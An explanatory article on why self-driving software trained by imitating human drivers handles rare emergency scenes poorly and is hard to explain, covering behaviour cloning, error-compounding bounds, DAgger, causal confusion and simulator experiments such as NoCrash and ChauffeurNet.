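# Why driving software trained to copy human drivers handles emergencies badly and cannot easily explain itself

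## How a car learns to drive by copying people

In imitation learning, engineers build self-driving software by recording people driving, then training a model to act as those people did. The alternative, writing the rules by hand, is how engineers have usually programmed the part that chooses the car's path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues, reports that imitation is still the main way to train single models that turn sensor readings into a planned path.

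### The pipeline and the single network

A self-driving car has to turn readings from cameras, and often from radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), into movements of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The older design does this in four stages. Perception software finds and labels the things around the car, such as a van or a cyclist. Prediction software estimates where each will be over the next few seconds. The planner chooses the car's path, and control software turns that path into steering and pedal commands.

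The stages pass each other lists that a person can read. If the car drives into a parked van, an engineer can check whether the van was on the list of objects. If it was, the fault lies in a later stage. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) names this traceability as the design's advantage. Dividing the work into stages also causes problems. Engineers tune each stage to its own target, the detector to detection accuracy and the planner to safety and comfort, so the system as a whole may not serve good driving. A mistake in an early stage also passes to every later one. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds that the planner is usually a set of handwritten rules, which cannot cover every situation on the road.

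An end-to-end policy replaces the chain with one model that takes in raw sensor data and outputs a planned path or control commands. Engineers train the whole model at once by measuring how far its final output was from the right one. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how much each adjustable number in the network contributed to the error, so training can adjust them all together. The data passed between the network's middle layers can be long arrays of numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning, rather than a list of vans and cyclists.

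Few current systems are that pure. Guan and colleagues call the term "end-to-end" overloaded because many models called that contain maps, object lists or safety checks. UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), is one network with separate parts for tracking objects, mapping the road, forecasting motion and forecasting which patches of ground other road users will occupy. All of these parts serve the final plan, but an engineer can display each part's output. When the car drives, a last step that involves no learning shifts the path away from ground that the network has marked as occupied.

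Another hybrid keeps the old perception stage and passes its list of detected objects to a learned planner. *PlanT* (2022) describes a network whose only input is the nearby vehicles and the route. Anything missing from the list has no influence on the path, so the choice of object categories matters a great deal. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) adds five kinds of object, including pedestrians and emergency vehicles. The developers gave emergency vehicles their own class, which the earlier version lacked, so that the model could react differently to an ambulance than to other traffic. PlanT drives in a simulator, which supplies a perfect object list, unlike a real car's perception software.

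### Behaviour cloning, step by step

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a model to predict the human's action or path from what the car sensed. A network that engineers at the chip company Nvidia built in 2016 is old but still the easiest example to follow from start to finish. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how the engineers mounted three cameras behind a windscreen and recorded the driver's steering along with the video. They asked drivers to stay attentive but otherwise drive as usual. By late March 2016 they had collected about 72 hours of driving data in sun, rain, fog and snow, mostly in central New Jersey.

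The team then took ten images a second from the recordings and paired each one with the steering command the driver gave at that moment. They included extra images from bends so that the network would not be biased towards going straight. They kept only stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, which removed turns, lane changes and, presumably, any moment when a driver pulled over for an ambulance.

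Training consists in making the network's command agree with the human's. Call the image $s$, the human's command $a$ and the network's output $\pi_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, about 250,000 of them here. Over $N$ pairs the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\pi_\theta(s_i)-a_i\bigr)^2$$

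The steering command is $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres, so a bend with a radius of 100 metres gives 0.01 and a straight road gives 0. The computer repeatedly runs images through the network, compares the network's commands with the human's, and adjusts $\theta$ slightly to reduce the loss. A model that plans a path has the same kind of loss, but it measures the distance between the model's path and the human's instead of the difference in steering.

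This formula has no term for collisions, traffic laws or people in the road. For a path planner, the plain loss is the same whether a half-metre error leads towards an empty verge or towards a firefighter. Because the loss is an average, a scene that lasts a few seconds out of 72 hours barely changes it. Many newer planners add penalties for breaking rules or a learned way of ranking several paths, partly for this reason.

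Once training ends, $\theta$ stays fixed. The Nvidia system computed and applied one steering command for each image from the centre camera, thirty times a second, and carried no plan over from one image to the next. Newer models mostly output a path, which is a series of points for the next few seconds. Control software steers the car along the start of that path until the model computes a new one a moment later.

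Recordings of good driving rarely show how to recover from a bad position. Bojarski and colleagues warn that a car trained only on human examples will slowly drift off the road. They therefore added shifted and rotated images to the training data, each with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. The drift is a mild case of covariate shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those that arise when the model drives. Chen and colleagues list covariate shift as a common problem of behaviour cloning, along with causal confusion, in which a model relies on a signal that is correlated with the right action but does not cause it.

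### Learning a score for paths

Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from recorded human drives, but what the model learns from them is a score. The clearest worked case is DriveIRL, a planner from the self-driving company Motional, which Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues describe in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Handwritten code proposes some 50 to 150 paths along the route, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A safety filter, also handwritten, throws out paths that fail its collision checks. A small network then scores the rest from features such as the time to a possible collision, the jerkiness of the ride and how well the path keeps to the speed limit. In training, the scores $r$ turn into a probability for the path $\tau^*$ that the human took:

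$$P(\tau^*)=\frac{\exp r(\tau^*)}{\sum_{\tau}\exp r(\tau)}$$

The sum is over all the candidate paths. Training on more than 500 hours of driving data from Las Vegas raises the probability of the human's path, so it comes to score higher than the others. On the road, the car follows the candidate with the highest score.

So only part of such a planner is copied from human drivers. The score can determine how hard the car brakes, but every candidate returns to the planned route, and learning cannot make the car take a detour that the handwritten code never proposes. The developers mainly wanted the car to behave well behind another car, and they had also removed lane changes from the recordings. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a later Motional planner that improves the proposals. It searches many possible sequences of moves for safe paths, then uses a learned score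 to pick the most human-like. The team tested it on more than 500 miles of real driving around Las Vegas.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, developers play a recording of human driving to the model and compare its planned path with the human's. The model does not control the car, so its errors do not affect what happens next, just as a learner in the passenger seat can call out the wrong move while an instructor drives without changing the car's course. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, in a simulator or on a road, and each error changes the situation it has to deal with next.

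Open-loop tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and developers commonly rely on them for learned planners. However, *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) cautions that an accurate path on a recording does not imply reliable driving. By 2016 Nvidia's team had a closed-loop simulator that used recorded video, warping each new frame to show the view from wherever the network's steering had put the car. When the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the team counted an intervention and treated it as six seconds of human driving, so ten interventions in ten minutes meant 90 per cent autonomy. On a typical drive on real roads in New Jersey, their car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another.

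In some simulators, only the car under test reacts to what happens around it. In *DriveE2E* (2025) and the simulated tests of DriveIRL, other road users replay their recorded movements whatever the car does, so a recorded firefighter will not respond to the car by stepping back or waving it away.

### A short history

In 1988 a neural network with 29 hidden units steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University along a 400-metre path through the woods, at half a metre per second. Pomerleau, in *ALVINN* (1988), had trained it on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads. Three years later, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), he instead used the camera images and steering of a person driving the van. About five minutes of human driving was enough for the van to drive itself at up to 20 miles an hour. He had to add fourteen shifted images for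 each real one, because a person who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to steer back to it.

Nvidia's 2016 network revived the idea with far more data and computing power. In 2023, UniAD organised a set of perception and prediction tasks around the planned path. Since then, developers have increasingly turned to generative models that borrow from language software and image generators, according to *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026).

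Researchers were drawn to copying human drivers first because it saved work. After half an hour of training, Pomerleau's first network could drive about as well as the conventional road-following software his colleagues had spent many months developing. Bojarski and colleagues wanted to avoid writing a collection of "if, then, else" rules, and Phan-Minh and colleagues had found that hand-tuning a planner to improve it in one place often made it worse elsewhere. Recordings of ordinary driving are also plentiful, whereas reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error against a reward, needs a setting where the model can make dangerous mistakes, nearly always a simulator. Chen and colleagues also mention that an end-to-end system might improve simply with more data and computing power, though this was as much a hope as a finding.

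### Two complaints

The first complaint about software that copies human drivers is that it makes mistakes in situations its recordings rarely contain, such as a street that fire crews have closed. The second is that nobody can easily tell why the car did what it did. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (MIT News, 2026) gives an example of both problems, in which a car brakes inexplicably and blocks the path of an oncoming emergency vehicle.

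Driving software trained to copy people is hard to explain partly because of its structure. Bojarski and colleagues note that their network has no clear boundary between the part that detects road features and the part that steers, so engineers have no intermediate list of detected features to check. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) focus on the person behind the wheel, who can hardly predict when an opaque planner will fail.

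A car can get stuck in front of a fire engine for reasons other than bad copying. Faulty perception could have stopped it. A car may also carry a fallback layer, separate and often rule-based software that can overrule the planner, for example by emergency braking, and that layer could have stopped it too. Companies also differ in how much of the planner they leave to learning.

A good answer to "why did it do that?" depends on who is asking. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that a driver who may have to take over has a few seconds. That driver mostly needs to know what the car will do next, such as whether it will stop for the hose across the road. An engineer has days, and wants to know whether the network failed to detect the hose or detected it and planned a path across it anyway, because the two faults need different repairs.

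A crash investigator has a stricter requirement. The explanation must be faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually produced the decision. A post-hoc explanation, which the software or its makers produce after or alongside the decision, may not be faithful, and a plausible one can lead the investigator to examine the wrong part. The fire captain is standing outside the car without a screen, and needs to know whether the car will stay where it is, whether it will respond to a hand signal, and how to get it out of the way.

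## The theory of why copying fails in rare situations

A model can match human drivers closely on recordings and still drive badly, because on the road its own actions determine what it senses next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a model's total error can grow with the square of the length of the drive, as mistakes lead to further mistakes. When a car has driven well up to a street that fire crews have closed, what the model learned from the recordings matters more, and other parts of the theory address that.

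### How small errors add up

Ordinary machine learning assumes that a prediction has no effect on the next input. A program that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph, but a driving model that steers slightly too far left gets its next image from slightly too far left. In a racing game described in *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015), the car leaves the middle of the road, the screen stops resembling the recordings, the model errs more often on the unfamiliar images, and the car soon goes off the road. This happened even though the model predicted steering on new recordings almost as well as on those it had trained on.

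A short derivation gives the size of the problem. Suppose a drive has $T$ steps. On the human's own recordings, the model's action at step $t$ differs from the human's with probability $\varepsilon_t$, which averages $\varepsilon$ over the drive. Each step has a harm score between 0 (no harm) and 1 (the worst possible).

Now imagine the human and the model starting from the same place. Until they first disagree they are in identical situations, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that the car may be somewhere the human never went, and the recordings give no guarantee about what the model will do. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at that step and at every later one, $T-t+1$ steps in all. Adding up the possibilities gives

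$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;\varepsilon T^2$$

One factor of $T$ appears because a longer drive has more chances for a first mistake, and the other because each mistake has more time to cause damage.

If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance $\varepsilon$ of leaving the situations in its recordings at each step, and never returns to them, the chance that it has left by step $t$ is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Adding these chances over the whole drive gives the expected number of steps off course. The last column shows the same model if it recovered at once from every error.

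| Length of drive | Chance of leaving | Steps off course, no recovery | Steps off course, instant recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 steps | 63% | 368 | 1 |

If the drive is ten times as long, the expected time off course is about 75 times as long. The factor would be closer to 100 if $\varepsilon$ were smaller. It is lower here because a car cannot be off course for more steps than the drive contains.

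$T$ need not be the number of commands the software issues. Bagnell recommends treating it as an effective horizon, roughly how long one mistake can go on having consequences. If every command counted, Nvidia's 2016 network, which issued thirty a second, would reach 1,000 steps in about 33 seconds, and any such car would seem bound to run off the road within minutes. The effective horizon is short for a wobble that the car corrects within half a second and long for a turn into a street full of fire engines.

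No proof can remove the square in general, because in some problems the total error does grow with the square of the number of steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to such problems and quotes Kääriäinen's formula for predicting a sequence in which each output feeds into the next. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps, close to the 4.9 in the table, even though a second mistake in his example can cancel the first.

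### Correcting the model while it drives

One might try to record people driving in every possible situation. Bagnell objects that there are far too many possible images, and that a model of limited size may not be able to handle them all anyway. Ross and colleagues proposed collecting only the situations that the model gets itself into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works like this:

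1. A person drives, and the engineers train a first model on the recording.
2. The model drives. In each situation it reaches, the person gives the steering they would have chosen, which the computer records but does not carry out.
3. The engineers add the new examples to all the old ones and train a new model on the whole collection.
4. They repeat the second and third steps for many rounds and keep the model that does best in validation.

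*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the person's job as saying whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have done. If the model drifts towards the verge, the next round of training includes examples of being near the verge, each labelled with how a human would steer away. The old examples stay in the training data, so the model keeps its earlier abilities. In early rounds the person can also drive part of the time, because a very poor model gets into situations that no later model will reach. Ross and colleagues found that leaving out this shared driving often worked best.

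For the best model that comes out of these rounds, they prove

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

Here $J$ is the total cost of a drive, $\hat\pi$ is the model and $\pi^*$ is the human. The term $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that a single model of the chosen type could reach on the situations collected over all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is an amount that does not grow with the length of the drive. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to $uT$.

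The quantity $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the human takes over immediately afterwards. If the human can always recover after five bad steps and $\varepsilon_N$ is 0.001, a drive of 1,000 steps has about five extra bad steps plus the constant, compared with 368 in the table. If even the human cannot undo the mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than the old one. In ordinary lane-keeping $u$ is small, but it may well be large once a car has driven onto a charged fire hose or wedged itself in front of an ambulance.

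The bound also depends on $\varepsilon_N$ being small, which isn't guaranteed. As Bagnell says, either the growing collection of examples becomes too hard for the model to fit, or one of the models along the way imitates the human well. The second happened in the racing game. Plain cloning failed three or four times a lap however much data it had, while DAgger, with the same number of human examples, soon got close to zero failures per lap.

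A racing game can be restarted after a crash, but on a road the second step of the algorithm puts a half-trained model in charge of a real car. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) notes that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a partly trained model reaches. If a safety driver grabs the wheel in time, the car never reaches the situations that the model's error would have led to, which are the ones that need labels.

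The labelling is also awkward. People steer by feeling how the car responds, but they would have to label by turning a wheel that has no effect on the car, or by watching video afterwards and supplying a steering angle for each moment. Nobody would let a poor model drive among firefighters to find out what it does wrong.

These objections mostly disappear in a simulator, where a program with access to the exact position of every simulated object can replace the human. Chen and colleagues cite several end-to-end driving projects that have used DAgger. An easier substitute is to add shifted camera images to the recordings, as Pomerleau and the Nvidia team did. These images help when a car is half a metre off centre, but shifting an image of an ordinary street cannot show the software what a closed street looks like.

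### When the square disappears, and when it gets worse

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the quadratic bound is often too pessimistic about plain cloning. Ross and Bagnell hold the error per step fixed as the drive gets longer, but longer recordings also contain more examples, so the error per step should fall. Suppose that training reduces the chance of any disagreement during a drive of $T$ steps to $\delta$. A drive with no disagreement adds no penalty, and a drive with one adds at most $T$, so the average added penalty is at most $\delta T$. If $\delta$ is 1 per cent, a drive of 1,000 steps adds at most ten on average. As a share of the worst possible penalty, this bound stays at $\delta$ however long the drive is.

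This result requires the model to give a probability to each possible action and to be trained with the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human's action. This loss is very large when that probability is close to zero. The result also requires that the model can represent the human's way of driving and that the same model is used for the whole drive.

This argument does not carry over well to steering. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that both earlier results rely on the model matching the human's action exactly most of the time. That is reasonable for a choice between left and right, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, and a model that is off by a thousandth of a degree has not matched it. They show that even for simple functions, a model's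 error can shrink steadily with more examples while its chance of an exact match stays at zero. In the quadratic bound, $\varepsilon$ is then 1, which makes the bound too high to be useful.

So they measured how far off the action was. They constructed problems in which any smooth, deterministic model has an error when it drives of at least

$$C\,\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

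where $H$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon_n$ is a rate at which error on the human's own situations can fall with $n$ recordings, $C$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how abruptly the model's output can change. Since $1.05^{100}$ is about 131, an error that was tiny on the recordings can be more than a hundred times as large after 100 steps, up to the cap. This happens even in systems where a disturbance dies away if left alone. Nor does it depend on how the model uses the recordings, so inverse reinforcement learning is no escape unless the learner also gets to practise.

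In the proof, the learner does not know which of two systems it is controlling. For example, two cars might respond differently to the wheel, and each might have a driver whose habits keep that car steady but would make the other swerve more and more. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which car is which. Not steering at all would be safe in both cars, but it would not be imitation. Whatever the learner copies, small errors will grow in one of the two cars.

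Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways around this problem. One is action chunking, in which the software commits to several actions at a time and carries them out before observing again. Another is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by refining random noise and so is not limited to one smooth response. They tested these on an artificial system designed to be difficult. Plain cloning did badly, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions did better still. But over time, sending random commands or none at all beat every learned model, because the system settled down by itself.

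Plain cloning also works if the human's recorded drives are spread widely enough over the possible situations. But in some cases where the system is unstable to begin with, no method can succeed from recordings alone.

Many newer planners output a path several seconds long, which looks like chunking, but they usually replace it a moment later, so it is unclear how much protection this gives. A planner that picks from a list of candidate paths is not smooth either, since its choice can jump from one path to another, and the formula above does not cover it.

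### A cue that is not a cause

All of these results start with an error by the model. But a street closed by fire crews is unfamiliar even if the car made no mistake on the way there, and what the car does next depends on which features of ordinary driving the model learned to rely on.

De Haan and colleagues give an example of a network that learns to rely on the wrong cue. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks match the recordings well, but the one with the dashboard drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the light is on. If a pedestrian steps out while the light is off, the network does not brake, so the light stays off.

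This error is called causal confusion. Testing the model on recordings it has not trained on, which is the usual check, does not reveal the error, because a human was driving in those recordings too and the light still came on when the driver braked. The link between the light and braking breaks only when the model takes over the pedals. The extra information has made the driving worse, although an engineer would expect it to help.

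A person could find the fault by switching the light on and off by hand and seeing that the human driver ignores it. De Haan and colleagues developed a method that trains one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then finds which subset contains the real causes by asking an expert a few questions or running some trial drives. DAgger can also help, because the expert will eventually say "brake" while the light is off.

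Real recordings contain subtler misleading cues than the light. One is the car's own recent speed, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. Researchers have measured the effect of this cue on driving models. At an emergency scene, the misleading cue might be the car in front. Most drivers who come to a blocked street find others already turning round, so a model could learn to follow them without learning to detect the fire engine. It would then do well only when there were other cars to follow.

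### The average of two good manoeuvres

Suppose an ambulance comes up from behind on a wide one-way street. Half the drivers in the recordings pull over to the left and half to the right, and both are fine. Write left as $-1$ and right as $+1$. If a model trained with the squared loss predicts $c$, its average loss is

$$\tfrac12(c+1)^2+\tfrac12(c-1)^2=c^2+1$$

which is smallest at $c=0$. The best prediction, by this measure, is to carry on down the middle in front of the ambulance, which none of the drivers did. More recordings of the same kind would only make the model surer of it.

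Lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon give this as the reason a driving network usually doesn't predict just one number. It can instead divide the steering range into bins and give each a probability, or output a mixture of several bell curves, so that left and right each get a peak. Diffusion models and planners that score whole candidate paths can also keep left and right separate. The car still has to pick one and stick to it. A model that chooses again many times a second, with no memory of its last choice, could go left, then right, and end up in the middle.

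A test that compares the model's path with a single human path has the same weakness as the squared loss. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that such a test counts a reasonable alternative as an error. In *WOD-E2E*, a collection of rare driving scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo, they had experts rate three possible paths at a critical moment on a scale from 0 to 10. They score a model by how close its path comes to the ones the experts rated highly.

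### What the driver knew and the sensors missed

Human drivers also react to things that are not in the recording. A driver may hear a siren two streets away and pull over while the road still looks empty. If the car has cameras but no microphones, the recording shows the driver pulling over for no visible reason. Suppose this happens in one of every thousand moments that look the same on camera. Under the squared loss, the model's best prediction is a thousandth of the steering needed to pull over. Under the log loss, the model gives pulling over a probability of 0.001 and normally stays in its lane. DAgger does not fix this, because the expert's corrections would depend on the same siren, which the car still does not record.

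Engineers sometimes create such a gap on purpose. In *Deep AutoRally*, a paper on fast autonomous driving, the expert can be a control program that uses GPS or other sensors that the finished network will not have. This is reasonable if the network can work out the same information from its own sensors, as it often can with the car's position on a track. However, a network that has only cameras cannot detect a siren that is still round the corner.

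Sometimes the software lacks information that was visible a moment earlier. Bagnell describes a drone that learned from a human pilot to fly between trees. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit the same tree sideways while avoiding the next one, because it reacted only to what was in view and could not remember the tree as the pilot did. Bagnell suggests adding memory, which a car could also need to keep track of a firefighter who has walked behind a truck. But a record of the past also contains the car's own earlier actions, which are the kind of cue that leads to causal confusion.

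Theorists call a model misspecified when no version of it could match the expert. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) discusses reinforcement learning methods that let the learner practise from situations in the expert's recordings, so that it does not have to explore everything from scratch.

### Why a good average can hide a total failure

Even with perfect sensors and no misleading cues, training gives rare scenes very little weight. Xu and colleagues searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for difficult and unusual situations. Their software picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent. People then checked these and kept about 30 per cent, or roughly 0.03 per cent of all the driving. That figure includes many other situations, such as cyclists, roadworks, stray animals and furniture in the road, so it must overestimate the share of scenes with emergency crews.

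If $p$ is the share of rare scenes, the average loss is

$$L=(1-p)\,L_{\text{ordinary}}+p\,L_{\text{rare}}$$

If emergencies make up 0.03 per cent of scenes ($p=0.0003$), a model that is always right in ordinary traffic and wrong in every emergency scores 99.97 per cent. More realistically, if two models are both right 99 per cent of the time in ordinary traffic, the one that also handles every emergency correctly scores 99.00 per cent overall, and the one that fails them all scores 98.97 per cent.

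Training minimises the same sum. Cutting the ordinary error from 1 per cent to 0.96 per cent lowers the total by more than fixing every emergency scene would. The two kinds of scene would count equally only if an error in an emergency scene carried about 3,300 times the loss of an error in an ordinary one. The $\varepsilon$ in Ross and Bagnell's bound is also an average of this sort, so it can be low even if the software fails at one kind of scene every time.

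Rarity is less of a problem when the usual behaviour is roughly right. A model that has seldom seen a sofa in the road may still slow down, because it has learned to slow down for other obstacles. But emergencies often call for the opposite of the usual behaviour. An officer may wave traffic through a red light, send it the wrong way down a one-way street, or hold it at a green. Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 approaches to a red light with someone standing in the junction, and in ten of them that person is an officer waving cars on. A model that always stops would match the human drivers in 99.9 per cent of these cases, and training it on another million ordinary red lights would make it more certain to stop.

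Automatic scoring can penalise the right response too. Xu and colleagues point out that one widely used score deducts heavily for leaving the road, though driving partly off it may be a sensible way to avoid an emergency. The score also rewards a comfortable ride, which hardly matters when something is falling into the car's path.

### From worst cases to real cars

The quadratic bound is a worst-case limit, and theorists built the examples that reach it for that purpose. The exponential result also comes from specially constructed systems, and neither result gives the failure rate of an actual car. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent over 1,000 steps, the expected time off course is about one step if the car recovers immediately and 368 steps if it never does. Both outcomes are consistent with the theory. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that carefully engineered plain cloning has worked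 well on several practical problems.

The theorems also assume that the model alone controls the car, leaving out any fallback layer or remote operator who takes over. Engineers cannot use the formulas to work out how often a given car will meet a closed street, or whether its network relies on the fire engine or on the queue of cars turning round in front of it. To find that out, they have to let the model drive and change the scene around it.

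## Experiments that show where copied driving breaks down

In simulators, models trained to copy drivers have stopped and never started again, drifted out of their lanes and run into parked cars. Several of these models had closely matched human drivers on recordings, and separate experiments show why such a match is a poor guide to how a model will drive. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2023, and the networks were small by today's standards. Newer tests use much rarer scenes, but most are open-loop, meaning the model's outputs don't affect what happens next, so they can't show whether the old faults have gone.

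### Repeating the last action

The car that brakes only when its dashboard light is on is a hypothetical example. De Haan and colleagues tested whether trained networks make this kind of mistake, using two standard control problems and three Atari games, including Pong. For each task, they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations. One network received the ordinary game screen, and the other received the same screen with a small symbol showing the expert's previous action.

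The networks with the symbol and those without it both predicted the expert's actions on fresh recordings almost perfectly. When they played the games, the networks without the symbol came close to the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. Those with the symbol needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the symbol had the lower error on recordings but also the lower score in the game.

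*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these were toy settings in which the researchers had added the misleading signal by hand. But the same thing can happen without an added symbol, because a network that receives the last few observations can often infer what the expert just did and repeat it. The paper calls this the copycat problem. A car with this problem that approached a parked fire engine at 30 miles an hour would tend to continue at 30, because cars in the recordings were nearly always moving at the same speed as a moment earlier.

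For driving, de Haan and colleagues relied on an experiment by Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One network saw the road from above, and a second also received the car's own recent path. The second network was better at predicting the demonstrator's actions, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower perplexity means the model gave the demonstrator's actions higher probability). When driving, however, it covered about half the distance, with 2.9 interventions against 1.3 and 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied so much between runs that they are weak evidence on their own. Wang's team had not set out to test for causal confusion, but the second network did worse on all three driving measures.

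*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports the same trade-off in another simulator. A small network given only the car's current motion scored 69 out of 100 for matching human paths and 51 for driving among simulated traffic. Adding two seconds of past motion raised the first score to 72 and lowered the second to 38. The extra history made little difference once the network also received the centre line of its route, so the harm depends on the model's other inputs.

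### Cars that stop and do not restart

A car's current speed can mislead a network in a similar way. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to train a network to copy an "expert" program that had access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian. They collected 100 hours of the program's driving in one small town with 2.9 km of road. The network received one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left at the next junction".

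In the NoCrash test, the car drives 25 routes in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time without a collision above a set force. Running a red light counts as a failure only if a crash follows. After training on 10 hours of data, the network completed 97 per cent of drives on empty roads in the town where it was trained, 83 per cent in regular traffic and 42 per cent in dense traffic. In a second town with unfamiliar weather, the figures were 90, 56 and 24 per cent.

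In some of the failed drives, the car stood still until time ran out. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds while the recorder takes ten images a second. That makes 300 examples of a stationary car, and in nearly all of them the right action is to stay still. A network can match the expert on more than 99 per cent of these examples by learning that a car with a speed of zero does not accelerate. When this network drives, it stops at a red light and then stays there after the light turns green, because its speed is zero. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. They attributed a failed drive to it if the car had not used the throttle for at least the last eight seconds.

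The researchers expected more training data to help, but in the hardest setting it made the driving worse. The table compares two networks on empty roads, one trained on 10 hours of driving and the other on 100.

| Test setting (no traffic) | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Out of time, 10 h | Out of time, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same town, same weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| Same town, new weather | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
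| New town, same weather | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town, new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

Performance collapsed only when the town and the weather were both new. In the new town under familiar weather, the extra data helped a little. A single pair of networks is weak evidence, because retraining the same network from a different random start could change its success rate a great deal. Of two networks that differed only in their random start, one crashed more often and the other kept stopping with nothing in its path. However, the team also repeated the training four times with a slightly different set-up, and the inertia problem again became more common as the data grew.

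The experiment does not show that more data harms driving in general, because all the extra hours came from the same few streets and mostly added more of the same driving. Recordings from a large fleet of real cars would be more varied. Training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image reduced the stopping but did not end it. Chen and colleagues caution that results from a simulator may not carry over to real roads.

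Codevilla and colleagues also mention, without figures, that the network reacted better to common car models and colours than to rare ones. A fire engine parked across two lanes is an unusual shape in an unusual place, and a network with this weakness might react to it late or not at all.

### What Waymo had to add to plain copying

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a planning network at Waymo on far more recordings, about 60 days of continuous driving by real people. Waymo's perception software drew a map of the scene from above, with vehicles as boxes and the state of each traffic light. The network planned a path on that map, so it did not have to interpret camera images.

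Plain copying was not enough, even with this help. The researchers built five versions of the planner to find out what was missing:

- **Plain copying** trained the network to reproduce the human's path. In half of the examples, the team hid the car's past motion so that the network could not simply continue it.
- **Synthetic mistakes** added recordings in which the team had moved the car by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drawn a smooth path back. Some of these altered drives hit other cars or left the road.
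- **Penalties** added a cost for overlapping another road user, leaving the road or straying from the shape of the intended path.
- **Half-weight copying** kept all of this but made matching the human count half as much.
- **Copying switched off at random** ignored the human's path in about half of the examples, so that in those only the penalties and related tasks guided training.

All five versions could stop at stop signs and red lights and follow a lane. They differed in situations that good drivers rarely get into, or where the car had to leave its usual path. In one test, run at four locations and five starting speeds, a parked car blocked part of a two-way street. In another, the car began off-centre and at an angle as it approached a bend. Each test had 20 variations.

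| Version | Parked car in the way | Off-centre start before a bend |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | Hits it about half the time, sometimes gets stuck behind it | Never recovers |
| With synthetic mistakes | Hits it about half the time | Recovers at lower speeds |
| With penalties as well | Hits it about half the time | Recovers at lower speeds |
| Half-weight copying | Hits it about half the time | Always recovers |
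| Copying switched off at random | Hits it 10% of the time | Always recovers |

Training on synthetic mistakes helped the network correct drift, as the shifted images had helped the Nvidia car, but the network still hit the parked car about as often. Those collisions fell sharply only when training also included penalties and sometimes let the network ignore what the human did. So the fault lay partly in the goal of copying, not only in gaps in the recordings.

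The last version did worse than the half-weight version when the car ahead was far slower. It twice tried to swerve around the car and clipped the edge of the road. It could also drive too aggressively in new and rare situations, for example by trying to overtake a slow vehicle.

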